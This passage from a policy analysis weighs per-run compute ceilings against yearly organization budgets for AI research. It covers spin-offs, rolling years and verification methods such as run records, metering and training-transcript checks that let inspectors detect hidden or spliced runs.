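A laboratory could also try to reset the count by renaming a project. Casper, Bailey and Schreier give no test for when a project ends. A model's release is a natural end, but a research question can stay open for years. If a laboratory closes a project at 3 × 10^22 FLOP and opens another the next day with the same staff, code and question, the old total should count toward the new project.

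Genuine restarts are harder to count under a project limit. A team may abandon an approach and return to it 18 months later with a better idea. If the old total carries over, the team has little compute left for the new attempt. If it doesn't, a laboratory can reset its total by waiting. The law could stop counting compute after a year, but the project limit would then be a yearly budget for one topic, and the inspector would still have to decide which runs belong to that topic. A yearly budget for the whole organization avoids that decision.

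### How laboratories divide their compute

Whether the choice of unit matters in practice depends on how much of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose original estimate compared OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 with the cost of the final runs for its released models, excluding the experimental runs that prepare for them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

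The last column of the table is a rough conversion to FLOP, assuming that chip utilization in experiments is half that in final runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Final runs' share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | 18 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | 37 percent |
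| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | 22 percent |

The conversion matters because Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar. Chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to fix bugs. Nobody has published the difference in utilization, so the figure of one-half is only an illustration. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

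By any of these estimates, a limit that counted only the final runs would miss most of the compute. But the estimates don't break down the experiments by size. The money not spent on final runs could have paid for thousands of small runs or a few dozen very large ones, so nobody outside these companies can tell how many of their experiments a given ceiling would forbid.

The final training run can also shrink while research compute grows. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI reports that companies kept building infrastructure, leaving more compute available relative to the size of training runs. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it is an upper limit on OpenAI's research spending.

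MiniMax is small by these standards, but a per-run ceiling would still let it use a great deal of compute in total. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, both within the ranges Denain and Wu use for training, $141 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 6,000 runs at the example ceiling.

### A cap on chips is already a yearly budget

An organization budget adds up all the experimental compute that one organization uses in a period and sets a maximum. The simplest version counts chips instead of operations, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much in a year. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities works this way. At the 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization that Scher and colleagues assume, the hardware-based formula gives a yearly total of

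16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

or fifty runs of 10^22 FLOP, about one a week. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips could complete eight of the example team's programs in a year. A laboratory that wanted to complete 30 would need about 60 H100s running constantly.

A cap on chips is stricter than a budget in FLOP because chip time can't be saved for later. A laboratory that leaves its machines off in August can't use them twice as much in September. The cap also covers evaluation, data generation and failed runs without needing a rule about what counts.

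The MIRI limit applies per cluster, not per owner. An organization with ten small, unconnected groups of chips in different cities could have ten times the compute allowed for one. Registered clusters in monitored facilities may be any size, so the limit isn't a budget for large laboratories. An organization budget would have to include every chip the organization owns or rents.

An organization-wide compute budget would also have to separate experiments from other work. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024, according to Epoch AI's sources. Counting that use toward the budget would restrict the company's products as well as its research, while excluding it would require a rule for mixed cases, such as a model that generates training data on the same machines that serve customers. The distinction may become harder to draw if models learn continuously after release.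 Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law may then have to specify whether serving customers is also training.

### Calendar years, rolling years and unused allowance

A budget of 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year can mean different things depending on when the year starts. With a calendar year, the count returns to zero on January 1. With a rolling year, the total for any 365 consecutive days must stay within the budget:

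c(t) + c(t − 1) + … + c(t − 364) ≤ B, for every day t

where c(t) is the compute used on day t and B is the budget.

A laboratory running 500 H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed would use the whole budget in about 23 days. If the budget covered a calendar year, the laboratory could start in early December, use one year's budget by New Year's Eve and the next year's by late January, and legally perform 10^24 FLOP in 47 days. If the budget covered a rolling year, the laboratory would have to stop after the first 23 days and could not resume until a year after it started.

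The rolling year is therefore better for a limit, although it requires daily totals. A researcher can still plan ahead, because the records show when past use will drop out of the count. A shorter period would prevent large bursts, but it could also block ordinary projects. If a laboratory could use only one-twelfth of its yearly budget in any 30 days, its limit for that period would be 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is enough for the example team's program but not for two such programs.

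Calendar years are adequate for rules that only determine who has duties. The sample clause in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A company that spends that much in one year stays covered through the next, so it can't escape its duties by cutting spending for a few months.

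Drafters must also decide what happens to unused allowance. If laboratories can save it indefinitely, one that uses none for four years could perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the fifth. If the allowance expires on a fixed date, laboratories have a reason to run experiments of little value just before that date. A rolling year has no such date, so there is less reason to let laboratories carry anything over. A drafter who wants some flexibility could let them carry over a small amount, perhaps a tenth of the budget.

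If laboratories could sell unused allowance, the total allowance would stay the same, but the unused part would go to whoever could pay the most, probably the largest companies. If the law is meant to slow the most capable laboratories, it should forbid such sales.

### Mergers and spin-offs

If every organization gets the same budget, a company can get more compute by splitting into several. The rule on common control prevents this for subsidiaries by counting them together, but not for a spin-off with new owners. Suppose a laboratory has used 4 × 10^23 of its 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then turns half of its research staff into an independent company. If the new company starts at zero, the two can immediately use 6 × 10^23 FLOP between them, whereas the laboratory had only 10^23 left before the split.

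The new company should therefore inherit the past year's compute use along with the staff and equipment, and the two companies should divide the remaining budget. But after a year each would have a full budget, so splitting would still give them more compute in total. To prevent this, the law could make them share one budget for several years, or for as long as they exchange unpublished results.

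Mergers create the opposite problem. Two laboratories that each used 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the past year would have a combined total of 8 × 10^23 when they merged. The merger shouldn't be an offense, and the merged laboratory could wait to start new experiments until its rolling total fell below 5 × 10^23. But that could take months, and it would discourage mergers between safety-minded laboratories as much as any others. Letting the merged laboratory use both old budgets for the first year would soften the change.

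### Small groups and large laboratories

A per-run ceiling is the same for everyone, but it favors large laboratories. A university group with 16 H100s might complete 25 runs of 10^22 FLOP in a year, while a company with 16,000 could complete 25,000. Among companies, Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined.

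A flat yearly budget has the opposite effect. The university group could never reach 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so the budget wouldn't affect it. MiniMax would have to cut its research compute by about 99 percent. A laboratory with a thousand researchers would have a hundredth as much compute per person as a group of ten.

One alternative is a compute budget for each researcher, but a company could hire people just to raise its allowance. Headcount is also a poor measure of research now that AI agents design and launch experiments. Another alternative is to limit every organization to the same percentage of its past use. Large companies would accept this more easily, but it would preserve their lead and reward whoever had used the most compute before the law took effect.

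The choice between a flat budget and percentage cuts depends on the purpose of the law. A flat budget suits a law meant to slow the most capable laboratories, because it restricts them while hardly restricting small groups. Percentage cuts fit better if the aim is to slow all research at the same rate.

### How a total budget changes experiments

Researchers who have to fit everything into one allowance will probably change the size of their experiments. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this in *AutoSFT*, where they gave an AI agent one H100 and ten hours to improve a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each round, the agent chose training data, fine-tuned the model and tested it.

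The agent used more data in each of the first four rounds, up to 264,000 examples. After that, it used less in every round, ending at 69,000, or 26 percent of the peak. Once it had a reasonably good model, it kept going with smaller rounds so that it could fit in more attempts.

He and colleagues then replaced the time limit with target scores and capped the data in each round at 10 million tokens. The rounds no longer shrank, and the agent stayed close to the cap. It also wasted a lot of work, because round 9 gave the best result and 23 more tested rounds followed it.

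These two setups resemble an organization budget and a per-experiment ceiling. The agent had a reason to save compute on each experiment when its total was fixed. When each experiment was capped but the total was unlimited, it used nearly the whole cap every time and kept running more experiments.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because He and colleagues changed several other things between the two setups, including the source of the data and the feedback the agent received, and each result comes from a single agent run. The limit was also set in hours rather than FLOP, and ten hours on one H100 at half its peak speed is only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, far below any ceiling under discussion.

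The laboratory with 30 projects would face the same pressure. Under a yearly budget of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, each project could use about 1.67 × 10^22, a little over half of what the example team used. The team could cut its use almost to that figure by stopping weak trials early in its sweep and training two seeds instead of five. A yearly budget could discourage careful repeats, as a strict rule on seeds does, but the laboratory could choose whether to drop repeats or whole projects.

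### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a broader case for choosing the organization as the unit. They want the law to cover large AI developers based on their spending, regardless of how much compute any particular model used. Their proposal determines who has legal duties and doesn't limit compute, but several of their arguments also apply to a ceiling.

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

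The rules for counting compute also keep raising new questions. Suppose a company uses a large model to discover a better design, then trains a small model with that design. The law would have to specify whether the small model inherits the large one's compute, and whether the answer changes if people did half of the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but the answers are technical, would need frequent revision, and might differ between states. A company's yearly spending changes more slowly, and legislators understand it better.

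They add that some risks don't come from any single model. For example, a company may fail to protect a secret training method, or may combine several models that are harmless on their own but not together. Banking regulators have long supervised institutions as well as products, because careless management can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

Heim and Koessler point out that training compute rises with cost, so a compute threshold, like a spending trigger, spares small developers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sees the same advantage. Protecting small companies is therefore not a reason to prefer a spending trigger.

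A spending trigger can also miss efficient developers. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well under $1 billion on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied. Lawmakers could lower the trigger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan allow, but the law would then cover more companies that pose little risk. Compute also gets cheaper over time, so a fixed sum buys more operations every year. Lawmakers should therefore set a research ceiling in FLOP, even if they use spending to decide which organizations must report.

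A later proposal would give the job to a self-regulatory organization, a body run by the industry under government supervision. As Lawfare describes it, the body's rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that companies would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. Lawfare proposes careful governance design to address these concerns, which would matter even more if competitors were setting each other's compute budgets.

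In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The suggested measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had described in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), is how well a model predicts text after its initial training. This would register gains in efficiency, which a count of FLOP misses. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. On the first point, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 scored roughly the same on this measure but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Laboratories waiting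 at such a limit could also spend the time finding better training methods, which is the work that a ceiling on experiments is meant to slow.

### A ceiling per run with a yearly budget

A law could use both a run ceiling and an organization budget, because each covers the other's main gaps. The table assumes a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP for each run together with its lineage, and a budget of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in any 365-day period. It counts trials and repeated seeds as separate runs. The example team's continuation is shortened to 355 billion tokens to keep its final model under the ceiling.

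| One year's work | Total FLOP | Ceiling only | Budget only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 500 separate runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^24 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The team's program once | 3.04 × 10^22 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The team's program 30 times | 9.1 × 10^23 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

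The laboratory in the last row could complete 16 programs in a year and would have to postpone the other 14.

Adding a budget also makes the ceiling easier to apply. If only a ceiling exists, inspectors have to decide whether 40 trials, five seeds or three similar studies belong together, because the law has no other way to limit them. With a budget, they all count against the same yearly allowance, so a laboratory gains nothing by renaming a project. The law can then count most runs separately and combine only those that contribute to one model. Basic research needs no special treatment, and the law no longer has to use the project as a legal unit, which removes most judgments about purpose.

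Counting by organization over time sets a looser limit on any single line of research. A laboratory could spend its entire compute budget on one question and compare fifty training methods at 10^22 FLOP each. If drafters fear a discovery from one large comparison more than a high overall rate of research, they also need a limit on related runs, which again requires judgments about the runs' purpose.

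The ratio between the two limits, fifty here, is the number of full-size runs a laboratory can do in a year. Drafters can check that number against what good research requires. Repeating one of the team's seed runs 59 times, the higher number that Choi and colleagues recommend, would use about 42 percent of the annual limit. A laboratory could do that once or twice a year but not routinely.

Small groups need not keep a yearly total if their hardware can't exceed the budget. A clause might say:

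*No run may exceed 10^22 FLOP, including the earlier training on which it builds. No organization may use more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP for experiments in any 365 consecutive days. An organization need not keep a yearly count if all the chips it owns or rents could not together exceed that total.*

Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, the exemption would cover a group with up to 16 H100s. If such a group rented another hundred for a month, it would have to start counting its compute, because those chips alone could perform about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days.

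## Keeping the record and checking which runs belong together

Applying a ceiling to a run and its lineage requires knowing where the starting weights came from. Applying a yearly budget requires a total of the compute used on all the organization's chips. The itemized reports that Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose list compute by activity, which is too coarse for either purpose. A research group therefore needs a record with one entry for every run, and an inspector needs ways to check the entries.

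### The run record

The record identifies files by their *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing anything in the file produces a different hash, so files with matching hashes are identical. A laboratory can give an inspector the hash of a checkpoint or dataset without revealing the file.

The table condenses the example team's record. The full record has a separate entry for each of the 46 runs, with the run's dates and the chips it used.

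| Field | Sweep | Seeds | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | W1 to W40 | S1 to S5 | K1 |
| Starting weights | Random | Random | Final checkpoint of S3 |
| Data | 25 billion tokens from dataset A | 200 billion tokens from dataset A | 400 billion tokens from dataset B |
| Code version | 1.0 | 1.1, with settings from W17 | 1.1 |
| Planned FLOP per run | 1.5 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^21 |
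| Actual FLOP per run | 1.5 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^21 |
| Purpose | Find settings for testing the new method | Test whether the new method works | Test the new method with longer training |
| Responsible organization | The team's university | The team's university | The team's university |
| Fate of the output | Deleted | S3 kept, the others deposited with the inspector | Kept |

The largest figure for a single run is K1's 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP. To find K1's lineage compute, the inspector looks up its starting weights, finds S3, and sees that S3 began from random weights. Adding the compute for K1 and S3 gives 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP. All 46 entries concern the new method, so the project total is their sum, 3.12 × 10^22 FLOP. For the yearly total, the inspector adds up every entry from the same university in the past 365 days, including other teams' entries.

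The last field matters because a model that still exists can contribute to later work. If the team reports that it deleted W17 and then averages W17's weights into another model, the two entries contradict each other.

### Declaring a run before it starts

Article IV of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is a useful starting point for advance declarations. The developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's total FLOP. The technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes during the run. The developer must also hand over checkpoints, including the final model, on request.

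To support a ceiling on experiments, the article would have to add starting weights and purpose to the required contents, because without them nobody could calculate totals for a lineage or a project. It would also have to lower its reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP if that is the ceiling, because every lawful experiment would otherwise fall below the threshold.

A reporting level of 10^21 FLOP would work better. The example team would declare its five seeds and its continuation separately, and these six declarations would cover 81 percent of its compute. It could declare the 40 small runs together, giving their number, largest size and total compute.

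The declaration also records the plan before the run starts. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers commit to a run's settings and data in advance by recording a hash of them. They could also hash a statement of the run's purpose. The hash wouldn't reveal the statement to the authority, but if the authority later audited the run, the developers would have to produce the original and couldn't rewrite it to suit the results.

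Cloud companies could help enforce this by asking for the run identifier for experiments above the reporting level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar system, in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute.

### Metering the run and comparing it with chip capacity

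Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, inspectors continuously verify chip use at every registered cluster. They may use cameras, the operator's statements about what the chips are doing, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these can't provide enough assurance, the operator must turn the chips off. Registration starts above 16 H100s, so the example team's machines would be exempt.

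In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain how an inspector could use such measurements to estimate how much work the chips did and check whether the declared runs account for it. Hidden work would make the declared runs seem to take longer or use more power than they need, or it would change the pattern of power use. Devices that copy the data passing between servers would reveal more than the meters, but they could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so they would have to keep only samples or analyze the data immediately.

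Suppose an inspector checks the example team's 16 H100s over 90 days. At half their peak speed, the chips could have performed 6.16 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. The 46 declared runs account for 3.12 × 10^22, or about 46 days of work. If the power meters show that the chips were idle for the other 44 days, the record is complete. If the chips were busy, they could have performed another 3.04 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for three experiments at the ceiling.

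The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of utilization. If the team says its code runs at 40 percent of peak speed when it runs at 50 percent, the declared work appears to need 57 days instead of 46. In the extra 11 days, the team could secretly perform 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. An inspector can reduce this gap by timing a short stretch of the team's code on similar chips.

Errors matter more at large laboratories. A laboratory running a thousand H100s at half speed performs 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, the laboratory could hide an experiment of 10^22 FLOP every five days.

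Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days at half speed would perform 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 770 times the example ceiling. Baker and colleagues warn that small uses of compute could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. Metering can therefore support a yearly budget, where a 5 percent error changes the total by 5 percent, but it can't show that a large laboratory ran no single experiment above 10^22 FLOP.

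### Saved weights and chip inspections

Inspectors need saved copies of the model to tell which weights a run started from, because meters don't show this. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, and a checker repeats a few of the segments between them to see whether the results match.

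Shavit extended this idea to enforcing limits on training. AI chips would save the weights in their memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. The developer would keep a *training transcript* containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the run that produced those weights. Small runs would need transcripts too, because without one the inspector couldn't tell whether the weights came from a small run or a large one.

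Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. For a run spread over a year, the formula simplifies to

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − qm/C)

where N is the number of inspections a year, p is the desired chance of catching the run, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The run would need m chips working for a full year, and q is the chance that a chip used in the run saved a copy of the weights in the past month. Shavit sets p at 90 percent and assumes one saved copy every ten days on average, which makes q about 95 percent.

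If a developer owns 1,000 H100s, catching a GPT-3-sized run (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) takes 243 chip inspections a year. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the same formula gives about 7,600, so inspectors would have to examine every chip seven or eight times a year. The calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before the limit aren't evidence of a violation. Physical chip inspections are therefore impractical for a ceiling this low, and inspectors would have to rely mainly on the developer's own checkpoints.

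### Proving where a run began

A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. An inspector can check the starting weights by running the same program with the same seed. Researchers also need to continue earlier runs, so a ceiling on experiments should also allow a run to start from a checkpoint already in the record.

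Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made a false history harder to construct by tying the seed to the data:

seed = hash(hashes of all the data, r)

The developer chooses the number r, so they can repeat runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data changes both, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that would have produced the same model.

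A team comparing two datasets may want to start both runs from identical weights, but under this formula different data produces different starting weights. A rule could let the team use one seed for the weights and another for the data order, but this would weaken the proof.

To check the example team's continuation, an inspector would do the following:

1. Compare the hash of K1's first checkpoint with the hash of S3's last one.
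2. Generate S3's random starting weights from its seed and compare them with its first checkpoint.
3. Choose several segments of both runs at random, repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the results.
4. Run cheaper tests on all the other segments.

The third step can't require an exact match, because small differences in how chips carry out calculations make repeated runs drift apart. The inspector instead calculates

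error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints / average distance the weights moved in the segment

and accepts the segment if the error is small enough.

Suppose the team tries to hide S3 by claiming that K1 started from random weights. It could put random weights at the start of K1's record, followed by checkpoints from the real continuation. The weights would then change much more in the first segment than in later ones, and rerunning that segment would not reproduce the change.

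Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested this kind of splice on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, joining the records of two runs after the ninth checkpoint. The splice caused a jump in the weights and also changed how well the model predicted earlier training text. A model is normally better at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades gradually, but the model after the splice showed no such advantage on text from before the splice. Testing for the advantage on 1 percent of the data and checking the seed together used about 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

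The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They also don't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model generates it, so the developer can't calculate a seed from it beforehand. This is a serious limitation now that reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training. Baker and colleagues add that a program that appears to train a model might instead copy in weights calculated elsewhere. Repeating the segment would reproduce the same false result, so the inspector would also need to examine the code.

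### What existed by 2025

Two years after these proposals, parts of them existed. Baker and colleagues describe an open-source tool that makes a limited kind of certificate, in which the hardware confirms which code and data produced a model. Several chip designers had also introduced or announced *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

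Nobody could reliably tell from the traffic between chips whether a cluster ran only the declared code, and researchers had done only limited experiments on detecting false transcripts. Hardware security was also weak. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing that a chip can be trusted.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware verification between countries that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and colleagues expected it to take two to five more years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

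### Which links an inspector can prove

Technical evidence is strong for some connections between runs and almost absent for others.

| Connection | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One run continues another | Matching hashes, repeated segments | Small additions can escape |
| Two runs used the same chips | Meters, cluster records | They may have nothing else in common |
| Two runs used the same data or code | Matching hashes | Both may come from a public source |
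| The same people controlled both runs | Contracts, payments, company registers | Informal agreements leave few documents |
| Both runs served one purpose | Plans, messages, interviews | The laboratory writes the plans itself |
| An idea passed from one run to the next | Similar settings, notes, interviews | The idea may have come from elsewhere |

The example team's sweep shows how limited the technical evidence can be. The team recorded that the seeds use settings from W17, and the inspector can confirm that the settings match. But if the team had left that note out, it could claim that it took the same learning rate from a published paper. The hashes couldn't show whether this was true, because the sweep and the seeds share no weights.

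The inspector would then have to ask people. Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and resident auditors at high-risk organizations. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively easy to start because they need no new technology. But they say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing they are. Interviews may therefore be less likely to expose an undeclared sweep, which needs only one researcher, than a secret project with thousands of chips, which may need many staff.

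Searches run by AI agents may leave better evidence than searches run by people. If agents read earlier results from a shared file, the laboratory can save every version of the file and log which agents read it. An inspector could then trace an idea from one trial to the next, which is rarely possible when colleagues share ideas in conversation.

Weights and machine time leave better evidence than purpose does, which is another reason to combine a ceiling on runs and their lineage with a yearly budget.

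### Runs that exceed their estimates

For a dense language model trained on a fixed dataset, the developer controls both quantities in the FLOP formula and has little excuse for exceeding a limit. The example team can program its continuation to stop at 355 billion tokens. The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because a model may write longer answers as it improves and so use more compute per attempt.

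Under the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a run above a threshold must report it and stop it, and the run may resume only with approval. The draft has no specific rule for a run that exceeds its own estimate but stays within the threshold. Under a ceiling on experiments, such a run could still use up compute that the organization needs for other work, so the record has to stay current. A clause might say:

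*Every run must have a declared maximum and must stop automatically when it reaches it. The developer may raise the maximum beforehand if the new figure is within every limit. If a run exceeds the ceiling, the developer must stop it, report it within one day, and not use or train the resulting weights without permission.*

The ban on using the weights removes most of the benefit of deliberately exceeding the ceiling, although the researchers still keep what they learned. All of the run's compute should count toward the yearly budget.

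### Crashes and restarts

When a run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint, the record should treat both parts as segments of the same run. Each segment needs two FLOP figures, because project and yearly totals include the lost work but lineage compute doesn't. If K1 crashes after 300 billion tokens and restarts from the checkpoint saved at 250 billion, its entries are:

| Segment | Starting weights | Tokens | FLOP performed | FLOP behind the final weights |
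|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1a | S3, final checkpoint | 300 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 | 4.5 × 10^21 |
| K1b | K1a at 250 billion tokens | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Total | | 450 billion | 8.1 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^21 |

The crash raises the project total to 3.21 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting lost work toward the budget is hard on groups with unreliable machines, but it keeps the record consistent with the meters and gives nobody a reason to report false crashes.

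A laboratory could still invent a crash to lower a model's lineage compute. To check, the inspector reruns the first training segment that followed the claimed restart. If the model really continued from the later weights, the results won't match.

Restarts can also conceal experiments. If a team sees that training is going badly, returns to an earlier checkpoint and changes the learning rate, the abandoned part was a failed trial. If the rule adds up the trials in a search, that part should count, even if the team calls it a crash. The two segments will have different settings in the record, which distinguishes this kind of restart from recovery after a crash.

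### Runs too small to declare

Small runs need entries in the record even when nobody has to declare them in advance, because thousands of them can add up to a large experiment. The software that starts a run can create the entry automatically, and an AI agent that launches five-minute trials can fill in the purpose of each one.

A default rule would encourage complete records. If the meters show the chips working when the record lists no run, that time could count toward the yearly budget as an experiment at the laboratory's usual utilization. If the example team couldn't explain its 44 extra days, its total would rise by 3.04 × 10^22 FLOP. Teams that use the same chips for other work, such as weather models, would have to record that work too.

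The default works only where there are meters. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme because monitoring them would mean surveilling private citizens, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable. A researcher with a few graphics cards would therefore have to be trusted to keep an accurate record.

### Secrecy and administrative cost

The example team needs little storage to keep the record. If it saves a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens in its six larger runs, it will have 140 checkpoints. These take up about 5 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, which is enough for the weights and the extra numbers that common training algorithms store. The tests by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud would use about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for all 46 runs, or 14 hours on the team's chips. Repeating one segment in 20 would take about two more days.

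These costs grow with the amount of research. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, and that very strict verification can make countries less willing to comply.

Auditing runs at random would cost less than checking them all. Suppose inspectors fully check one run in 20, and a full check always exposes a false starting point. A laboratory that lies about one run has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. If it divides a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 into 300 runs and lies about the start of each, that chance falls to about one in five million. Random audits would therefore reliably catch large models built in small pieces, but they would usually miss a single oversized experiment, so the penalty for a false entry would have to be high.

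Secrecy is the harder problem, because the code and data in a transcript may be a company's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes checking transcripts on a *trusted cluster*, a group of machines that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes, then loads the real files onto the cluster, which reports whether they match the hashes and pass the tests. Confidential computing could do the same on ordinary machines, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it's unlikely to be secure against every method available to a state.

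The MIRI draft limits leaks by supervising access to data and forbidding inspectors to take away storage devices or data. But its technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, so a report about an American laboratory's training code would reach the Chinese government. A country applying the ceiling only to its own laboratories could avoid this.

Trusted clusters can't protect secrets that researchers reveal in interviews. A researcher who has to explain why two runs answer different questions may have to disclose what the laboratory has learned and what it plans to try next. A project limit would therefore expose more of a laboratory's plans than a limit on runs and chip time, while producing less reliable evidence.
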